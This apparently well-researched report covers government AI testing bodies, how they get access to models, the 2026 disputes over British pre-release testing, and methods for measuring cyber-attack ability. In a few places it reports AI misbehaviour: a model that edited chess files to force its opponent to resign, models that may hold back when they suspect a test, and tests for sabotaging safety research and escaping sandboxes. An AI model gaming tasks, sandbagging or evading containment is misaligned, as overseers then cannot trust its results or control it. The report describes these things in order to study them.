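# Government testing of advanced AI: what it can measure and how the findings are published

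## Which government bodies test advanced AI, and for what purpose

Since 2023, several governments have set up technical bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems for abilities and behaviour that could cause serious harm. They check, for example, whether a model can break into a computer network without human help, or whether it gives a novice useful advice on making a biological weapon. Britain opened its institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada and Australia followed, while the European Union gave the task to an office that also enforces its AI law. Much of the work is pre-deployment testing, done before a company releases a model to the public. Most of these bodies cannot stop a release, but they report their results to developers, to other parts of government and sometimes to the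 public.

### What a technical assessment is

In a technical assessment, experts from outside the developing company run experiments on an AI model to find out what it can do, how it tends to behave and how well its protections hold. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, compares this with car safety testing. The US road-safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls, publishes the data and then sets national standards. Government AI testers also run tests and publish some of the results, but they mostly have no power to set requirements, and they usually need the developer's agreement to test a model before release.

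Developers also test their own models, often with deeper access than any outsider gets, and publish a summary in a system card, a document on the model's abilities, risks and tests. But developers have a product to sell, and their staff may lack an intelligence service's knowledge of hostile hackers, which government testers can ask for. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) from Britain's AI Security Institute lists the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies among the institute's close partners.

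In a legal audit, an auditor checks whether a company has met its duties under a statute or contract, and can conclude that it complied or breached them. A technical assessment produces estimates, such as how often a model completes a simulated attack with a given amount of computing power. Someone other than the assessor has to decide whether a success rate of, say, four in ten is too high.

An academic benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so researchers anywhere can use it to rank models against each other. Government testers both use and build benchmarks. Britain's AI Security Institute has released one that measures whether AI systems can break out of the closed environments in which testers run them. But testers can't tell from a ranking under standard conditions what a determined, well-funded attacker could get out of a model. To find out, they have to choose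 the prompts, tools and computing budget that bring out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. The institute reported in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computing changes the ability that testers measure, so a low score may only mean that they stopped the test early.

Testers use elicitation in capability tests, which measure what a model can do when it gets help to do its best. Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. *AI Safety Forum*, a July 2026 speech by the Australian minister Charlton, describes a chess experiment that shows why testers need both. Researchers told leading models to beat one of the world's strongest chess programs. One model, in a losing position, edited the files that stored the positions of the pieces, which forced its opponent to resign. A test of chess skill or file editing alone would have missed this behaviour,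 which the model repeated in dozens of games without anyone suggesting it.

Testers also examine safeguards, the measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output. Safeguards may prevent ordinary users from using a model's dangerous abilities, so a capability score alone is a poor measure of how dangerous a released product is.

Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many of them are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Once such a model is released, a government can test it without permission, but the developer can no longer recall it, and a skilled user can remove its safeguards. More and more tests involve agents, which are models that are given tools and carry out a task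 over many steps with little or no supervision.

### The British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute grew out of a task force that the government set up in the summer of 2023. By September, after 11 weeks of work, the task force had an advisory board of national security and machine learning specialists, according to the institute's chronology. On 2 November, at the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, political leaders and large AI companies agreed that advanced models needed testing, and the task force became the AI Safety Institute, as it was first called. The institute says it began evaluating frontier systems that month. By February 2024 it was testing models before release. In May 2024, with just over 30 technical researchers, it published its first results, which covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, agents, and how well safeguards worked.

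The law firm HSF Kramer, in *Australia to establish AI Safety Institute* (2025), summarises the British institute's functions as technical evaluations, foundational research and information exchange. The research has expanded considerably. By February 2026, a coalition around the institute had raised £27 million for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and was funding 60 projects.

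In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The renaming changed the justification for the institute's work more than its range, which still extends beyond cyber attacks and weapons. Since then, the institute has published tests of whether models would sabotage safety research, a large study of how chatbots persuade people, and work on whether humans will still be able to oversee more capable systems.

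According to its factsheet, the institute's testing is meant to inform policy and its daily contact with companies, which use the findings to strengthen safeguards and decide how to release a model. The government also wants the published results to counter "hype and misinformation" about what the systems can do.

### The American centre and its three names

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Commerce Department. In April 2024 it signed an agreement with its British counterpart to test models together, and late that year the two institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

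On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed under the guise of national security and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations focused on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to assess adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors in them, and resist foreign regulation that it considered burdensome to American technology.

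Observers disagreed about how much changed when the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. In July, Carvao (2025) called the change a pivot from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes a statement welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) took a middle view, describing more attention to the potential of commercial systems and continued evaluation of their safety and vulnerabilities.

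The centre's later publications give some support to both readings. MacKenzie's reading looks right on methods, since NIST's list of the centre's work includes guidance on evaluation statistics and, most recently, a draft on measuring uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it. The draft is open for public comment until 22 February 2027. Carvao's reading fits the choice of models better. The joint reports of 2024 covered American models, while the models named in the list after June 2025 come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai. This is evidence only of public priorities, because the list covers published work and not what staff tested in private. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as the spread of AI through the US economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, strategic competition with China, and the secure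 deployment and protection of American systems.

The testing centre's third name came from a change in federal vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. Agencies must change their letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The legal definition stays the same for now, but the president's science adviser was given 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. NIST edited its topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order. By 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), the testing centre had become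 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Some other agencies still wrote "AI" in December, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

American federal documents now use "superintelligence" for every system that the law already defined as AI, including the most modest, whereas researchers normally use it for a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's practical situation has changed more than its mandate. According to ABC News, by November 2026 it had no permanent leader, its officials were reporting informally to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research.

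CAISSI is also no longer the only American tester. Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) evaluates new models with a secret benchmark to determine which of them count as frontier models. It does so under a White House order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Because the benchmark is secret, the NSA's testing is much harder for outsiders to judge than CAISSI's evaluations, which are unclassified by mandate.

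### The other bodies and the international network

The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024, is the only one of these bodies with legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it acts as a regulator that can demand information from the makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose fines. These enforcement powers are due to begin in August 2026.

Australia kept testing separate from regulation, though its early statements did not clearly distinguish them. *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, the founding release by Ayres and Charlton in November 2025, promised an institute able to ensure that companies comply with Australian law. By July 2026 Charlton was calling the institute "a national testing capability" that works with regulators "without being a regulator itself". iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator* reported that in November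 the government proposed a separate AI safety regulator, after an AI agent had accessed a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurer.

The same founding release commits the Australian institute to "delivering technical assessments" and to publishing research that informs industry, academia and the Australian people. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *About us*, however, describes its research mainly as evidence for government and leaves the National AI Centre to turn the findings into guidance for businesses and the public. The first publication, the Australian AI Safety Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), followed this pattern. Commissioned from the Gradient Institute and released on 10 August 2026, it is a framework for the risks that arise when agents of different organisations interact. The National AI Centre released a plain-language version, Solomon's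 *When AI agents interact* (2026), on the same day. Neither reports tests of a particular frontier model, although Charlton had told the July forum that the institute began testing such models in its first month.

Japan's institute, founded in February 2024, is part of a government agency for information technology. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. South Korea placed its institute in a state electronics research laboratory in November 2024. Canada launched its own institute the same month.

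China has no single government body for testing advanced AI. Since August 2023, providers of public chatbots and similar services have had to complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This process deals largely with models' output, including political content. State-backed laboratories separately study risks from advanced AI, such as cyber attacks and biological misuse.

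Many of these bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until the turn of 2026. It first convened in San Francisco in November 2024. Members run joint tests to find out whether different teams can measure the same thing in the same way. Singapore, Japan and Britain led one on whether models follow safety rules in different languages, and Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia took part, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The department's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes another joint test, of agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. The network develops shared testing methods but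 has no staff of inspectors and does not approve models.

### What the bodies can spend

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to ABC News. That puts the British budget at roughly $80 million. The United States has most of the leading developers but spends far less on its public testing centre than Britain does, though this comparison excludes any NSA spending.

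*Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) gives the smaller institutes' funding in Australian dollars. Australia has set aside A$29.4 million over four years, or about A$7 million a year. Singapore's institute gets around A$11 million a year and Canada's about A$50 million over five years. Britain has far more, with around A$460 million from its 2025 spending review. Yet OpenAI alone spent US$19 billion on research and development in 2025, about 1,900 times CAISSI's yearly allocation. No government tester can repeat everything a developer does, so each has to choose which risks to test for.

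### Which risks they name, and which they leave out

The table is based on the bodies' own accounts: the British institute's factsheet, NIST's page on CAISI, the Australian institute's page and Charlton's speech, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025.

| Body | Cyber attack | Biology and chemistry | Loss of control | Influence on people | Foreign models |
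|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | Yes | Yes | Yes, including unintended autonomous behaviour | Yes | No separate category, though it tests Chinese open-weight models |
| CAISSI (United States) | Yes | Yes | Not named | Only as malign foreign influence | Yes: abilities, adoption, backdoors |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, with radiological and nuclear risks | Yes | Yes, as harmful manipulation | No separate category |
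| AI Safety Institute (Australia) | Yes | Biology | Yes, as misalignment | Yes, through chatbots | No separate category |

Every row includes cyber attacks and biology. The bodies differ most on loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop a system. Britain, the EU and Australia name this risk, or the misalignment that could lead to it, for any developer's models. The closest item in CAISI's mandate is "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. The mandate introduces its list of demonstrable risks with "such as", so it could cover other risks, but the list does not mention American models that deceive their own users.

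Government testing of advanced AI mostly leaves out bias, privacy and effects on jobs. Charlton argues that consumer, health and workplace regulators already have laws for familiar harms such as unfair automated decisions, unsafe medical devices and the surveillance of workers, so an institute for frontier risks should study what those regulators cannot yet see. The division is also practical, because a tester can measure in a laboratory whether a model finds a software flaw, while its effect on hiring or wages depends on who uses it and how. Charlton's argument is weaker where the existing regulators lack technical staff, and Weatherall points to harms that are already here, including deepfakes, scams, and chatbots that have isolated teenagers.

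There are more exceptions than the mandates suggest. The release announcing Australia's institute mentions legal standards of fairness, and its head, Kate Conroy, has said that the institute will also address immediate harms, with attention to the most marginalised people. China's standard for public AI services covers discrimination. The AI Security Institute has worked on preventing AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and in February 2026 it published a pilot study with the British government's Future of Work Unit on how much AI models raise workers' productivity in common tasks.

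## How governments get access to models

A government that wants to test a closed model before its release has to get access from the company that made it. In Britain and the United States, developers provide access under voluntary agreements, while the European Union has a legal power to demand it. A developer that grants access voluntarily decides which version the testers see and how long they can work on it, and both affect what they can find out.

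### From agreement to release

Access starts with an agreement between the government and the company. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026) describes American agreements that cover evaluations before release, assessments afterwards, and joint research. They also allow testing in classified environments, which matters because a test of dangerous knowledge may draw on secret information. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes, so several agencies may work on the same company's model.

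The developer gives testers a pre-release version of the model. If the model is closed, testers usually access it over a network while it stays on the developer's computers. The developer may keep training the model or adjusting its filters during the tests, so the version customers get may differ slightly from the one tested. Careful testers repeat at least some of their tests on the final version.

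The testing window is the time between when testers receive a model and when it is released. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of national security vetting, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). That leaves little time for a study in which volunteers work with a model for weeks, but it is a long wait for a company racing its rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). With so little time, testers need most of their experiments ready before the model arrives, and they have good reason to prefer tests that a computer can run and score.

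The testers then report their findings to the developer, who can repair a weakness and send back a new version. NIST gives "driving voluntary product improvements" as one purpose of its agreements. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), an opinion piece friendly to Britain's AISI, reports that the institute's pre-deployment evaluations have identified dozens of vulnerabilities. The developer then decides whether to release the model, change it or wait.

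### What each level of access allows

The lowest level of access is the public interface, the website or API that any customer can use. It lets testers examine the product as the public will use it, with its safeguards in place, and they need no agreement with the developer if the model is already released. When the model refuses a request, the refusal shows that a safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have done the task.

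To estimate what an attacker could get from a model if its safeguards failed, testers need a version with the safeguards off. The developer may switch off the filters or supply a model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. NIST reports that American developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. The resulting scores, including those for computer attacks, describe a system that ordinary customers can't use. To measure how well the safeguards hold, testers also need the ordinary version.

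Another kind of access is to the model's written reasoning. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary of this text or hide it. If a model fails to break into a simulated network, a tester may learn from the full reasoning that it lacked the necessary knowledge, misread the instructions, or suspected a test and held back. These explanations have very different consequences for safety, but the final score is the same for all of them. The text is still imperfect evidence, because a model's written steps may not match the computation that produced its answer.

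The deepest form of access is a copy of the model's weights, the trained parameters that make it up. A tester with the weights can run the model on government computers, where the developer cannot watch or stop the tests. The tester can also examine the model's internal activity as it runs, and train it further to see what someone who stole the weights could make it do. Developers of closed models have strong reasons to refuse this access, because the weights are among their most valuable possessions and a leak would be irreversible.

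More access allows better tests but increases security risks. RUSI (2026), a defence think tank in London, used a series of workshops to develop an "Access–Risk Matrix" for closed models, which charts the risks of different types of evaluation and access, along with ways to reduce them. This approach is sensible because the right level of access depends on the question. A tester needs only the public interface to check whether a filter blocks a dangerous request. A tester studying what a hostile state could do with a stolen model would ideally have the weights.

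### Open-weight models

A tester can get the deepest level of access to an open-weight model by downloading it, without the developer's agreement or knowledge. The tester can then repeat experiments as often as the budget allows and return to the same model years later. Because the developer can't change a downloaded copy, other laboratories can check the results on exactly the same system.

This is how CAISI has tested Chinese models without agreements with their makers. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released as an open-weight model on 16 June.

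Testers have the freest access to open-weight models, but unless the developer chooses to share a model early, a government first sees the weights when everyone else does. If testers then find a dangerous ability, they can warn hospitals or software companies, but it is too late to ask the developer to hold the model back. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists insufficient safeguards for "irreversible release" among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The committee also notes that Chinese developers are increasingly producing open-weight models.

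### The American agreements

The first two American agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of companies to five. NIST said that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not been released.

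These agreements are voluntary, but within weeks of the May announcement it became less clear how free companies were to act independently. In June the Commerce Department effectively banned Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, through a directive that blocked foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic took both offline days after unveiling them. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, attributes the ban to the department's concern that users could get around the models' guardrails. About two weeks later, on 26 June, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said it would offer GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien reported that OpenAI objected to such a process "becom[ing] the long-term default".

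In July the news channel CNBC reported that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the strongest models from both companies. Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that this account came from two unnamed people. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

CAISI's agreements cover only the testing of models, not the choice of their customers. But a company that has just seen the government take a rival's product off the market has an obvious motive to cooperate with government testers, whether or not its agreement says testing is voluntary. The company also can't easily know what would satisfy the testers, because the government has not published its framework for the tests.

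### Mythos 5.1 and the dispute over British testing

British testers have no comparable leverage over American companies, and in 2026 they did not get early access to a major model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic launched it on 1 September for approved partners only. The model had relaxed safeguards, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and Jones describes it as a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given the model to American testers but not to AISI. It was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release.

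In its launch announcement, Anthropic wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access. The Cabinet Office would say only that AISI continued to collaborate closely with companies, including Anthropic. The claim that the decision caused concern inside the British government and AISI has weaker support than these on-the-record statements because it comes from unnamed Financial Times sources (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

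Usually, when a developer skips pre-deployment testing, AISI loses time and the deeper kinds of access, but it can still examine the product through the public interface once it goes on sale. AISI could not do this with Mythos 5.1, because the model never went on general sale and only American organisations had access.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Kelly names the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched two days earlier. Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. An unnamed senior official explained that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". An unnamed British official confirmed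 the report to Bloomberg the next day.

The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before the models went to partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This has some logic, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws gives its first users a head start, which they can use to repair their own systems or attack someone else's. But AISI works closely with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so a delay for AISI may also delay British defenders.

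The official's claim about "every" new model is harder to accept as stated. According to Jones, AISI tested OpenAI's Astra model in the first week of September, when the company released it. The public accounts don't show whether American testers had finished with Astra by then, in which case the policy was followed, or whether the White House began to insist on the policy only later.

The reports also leave open how far the companies complied. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, and pointed to Mythos 5.1. According to Stan, neither company would discuss the request with reporters, and the White House did not respond. The accounts of two separate unnamed officials, one in each government, make it quite likely that the request was real, but they are much weaker evidence of what each company then did.

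On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, relied on the Telegraph's report and included no confirmation from the administration or either company.

The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the following day, is better evidence because it is on the record. In it, the government announced that AISI was now testing the newest advanced models, after joint work with major AI companies and the US government. The announcement fits the Telegraph's story well, though it doesn't mention an American reversal or name any models. AISI had probably regained access to some new models by mid-October, but it is unknown whether Mythos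 5.1 was one of them.

### Legal powers in the EU and Britain

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office a right to demand access to models, which AISI lacks. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether it is complying with the law. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Systemic risks are the Act's term for large-scale harms from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, and it can ask for source code.

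A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers' duties under this part of the Act began in August 2025, a year before the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin. It is unclear whether the AI Office has yet used its power to evaluate a model.

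Even so, the Act lets a developer put a model on sale without waiting for the AI Office to examine it. The law covers models that companies place on the EU market, so a model offered only to selected American organisations, as Mythos 5.1 was, may fall outside it.

Britain has no equivalent power. In August 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. The 18 November report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access as a gap to close. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". Voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

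The closest the government has come to legislating is an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services and their suppliers. Ministers tabled the amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment's stated purpose is to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, and secondary legislation and consultation are to follow.

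In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly. Smith argues that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and impose sanctions if they refuse. A developer could come under the bill indirectly, as a critical supplier, if an energy company or a data centre used its model.

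How much power the government would gain probably depends on the secondary legislation. Even on Smith's reading, the power seems to depend on a model's use in British services, which would usually come after release, so it would be a poor substitute for pre-deployment testing. The bill is not yet law. On 24 November the Commons considered the Lords' changes, and the Lords are due to take the bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

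### Whether testers should depend on goodwill

The main arguments for voluntary access are speed and candour. CAISI could renegotiate its agreements without waiting for Congress, and NIST says it drafted them to accommodate rapid changes in AI. The EU's procedure is slower by design. The AI Office must consult a board of member states before an evaluation, and a formal request for access must state its legal basis, reasons and a deadline. These steps protect companies from arbitrary demands but would take up much of a 30-day window.

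Besides a working connection to the model, testers need the developer's engineers to explain how to get the best out of it and admit where they think it is weak. This candour is harder to measure. If the findings could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would want to check every answer first. CAISI's experience gives some support to the argument that developers are more open without that threat, since they have often given it unreleased models and versions without safeguards. But those developers were also dealing with a government that could restrict their sales, so goodwill may not fully explain their cooperation.

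Smith also worries, on commercial grounds, that regulation delays new models. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures are a weak argument against a British testing law. AISI had no legal power to demand models, so compulsory testing can't have caused the British delays, and the four-percentage-point difference between Britain and the EU could have many causes.

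The argument against relying on companies' goodwill is that it lets them control how they are tested. A company can provide a version that is harder to test, allow too little time or withhold a model altogether. A tester that wants access to the next model also has a motive to be gentle about the last one, though outsiders can hardly tell whether this has ever changed a finding. The risk of losing access is no longer hypothetical. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI's way of working, built around early access to the most advanced models, "has been under threat".

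With a reserve power, AISI would keep working by agreement and use the law only if a company refused. This might combine some of the advantages of both systems. The MPs' committee leans this way, since it wants statutory powers but also wants voluntary cooperation protected and strengthened. Companies might become more guarded even if AISI never used the power, but those that already cooperate would have little to fear from it.

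The September dispute exposes a harder problem for any British law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Britain could make testing a condition of selling a model to British customers, and a company that wanted those customers would have reason to comply. But that condition would have had little effect in the case of Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. And if the US government asks an American company to hold a model back while the British government orders it to hand the model over, the company will probably do what the US government asks.

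## Measuring the ability to attack computer networks

Breaking into computers is one of the dangerous abilities that governments can measure most easily, because a program can check whether a break-in worked. A tester builds a target, gives the model tools and an instruction to break in, and records whether it succeeds.

AISI's tests have become steadily more realistic since 2023, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Staff began by questioning models in a chat window, moved on to short security puzzles, and then built simulated company networks for models to attack. They also rate short tasks by how long a skilled person needs to complete them, which lets them track models' progress over the years. Realistic tests take a lot of resources, and in May 2026 AISI had a large collection of short tasks but only two simulated networks from which to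 draw its most realistic results.

### Short security puzzles

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, a format that testers borrowed from hacking contests, the model tries to find a short piece of text, called a flag, hidden inside a small target such as a website or a program. It can read the flag by finding and exploiting a weakness in the target. Testers give the model the task, access to the target and a set of tools. They also limit its tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, which restricts how much it can think and try. The model passes if it submits the right text. Scoring is automatic, so testers can run each model on every puzzle several times.

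AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty, from tasks for a technical person with no security training to tasks for an expert. Apprentice-level tasks are for someone with less than a year's experience, and expert tasks typically require more than ten years. According to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 and about half by the time of the report. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

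A 73% score on these puzzles doesn't mean the model could do 73% of an expert's job. Someone solving a puzzle knows that the target has a usable flaw, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a system that has none. Each puzzle also tests one skill in isolation, while real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, adds that puzzles poorly represent the monitoring that defenders do. AISI started by adapting public puzzles, but built its own networks because of these limits.

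Puzzles are still useful for finding out which skills a model lacks. The security firm Irregular gave two OpenAI models sets of short challenges, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the scores by skill. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% at finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 85% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. At evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. A single overall score would not have shown that the newer model had improved at the first skill but hardly at all at the second.

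### Tasks graded by human working time

A success rate depends heavily on which puzzles the tester chose, since easy ones raise every model's score. Testers can get a more meaningful scale by recording how long a skilled person needs for each task. AISI took this method from METR, a research non-profit that developed it for software engineering.

The model receives the same things as in an ordinary puzzle and passes in the same way. Only the analysis changes. The tester fits a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t:

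P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

Here h is the model's time horizon at 50% success, meaning the length of task it completes half the time, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the chance of success is one half. Because the curve uses logarithms, doubling a task's length always lowers the odds of success by the same factor, whether from 10 minutes to 20 or from five hours to ten.

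Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. For a one-hour task, log 4 − log 1 is about 1.39 in natural logarithms, and the formula gives a success rate of 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. For a 16-hour task, it gives 20%. This hypothetical model has a time horizon of four hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%, so a time horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate.

AISI now reports the stricter figure. Its May 2026 paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies to tasks like those in AISI's collection, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. The model itself may take more or less than 16 minutes. It also can't do everything an expert does in that time, because models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly and complete others that people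 find hard.

The human completion times are the weakest part of the method. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on those. Each task is also self-contained, so even a 12-hour one leaves out much of what makes attacking a company hard.

### How quickly the time horizon has grown

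Testers can calculate a doubling time from the horizons of models from different dates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best model's horizon was one hour in January and four hours ten months later. The horizon doubled twice in ten months, or once every five months. In general, the doubling time is the number of months between the two dates divided by log₂(h₂/h₁), where h₁ and h₂ are the earlier and later horizons.

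The December 2025 report estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete at 50% success was doubling roughly every eight months, and described that figure as an upper bound on the doubling time. Task length rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. By February 2026 AISI had a new internal estimate of 4.7 months at 80% success, which it published in May. Task length grows almost threefold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and nearly sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months.

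The change from 50% to 80% success probably doesn't explain the faster rate. In the formula, horizons at different success rates grow at the same rate as long as b stays the same, and AISI says its November 2025 estimate was eight months at both success rates. The choice of period may explain more. The 4.7 months describe progress since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, while the December report's chart begins almost two years earlier. Progress did speed up, but some of the speed-up had probably happened before AISI made the slower estimate.

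Other estimates for the recent period are similar. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019. AISI also tested how much its own estimate depended on any one model, and leaving out a single model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

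All these studies use METR's method, so they could share its errors. If every task really took a person twice as long as the testers thought, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. But if the testers overestimated the time needed for long tasks more than for short ones, they would also overstate how fast horizons are growing, and AISI has the fewest human completion times for long tasks.

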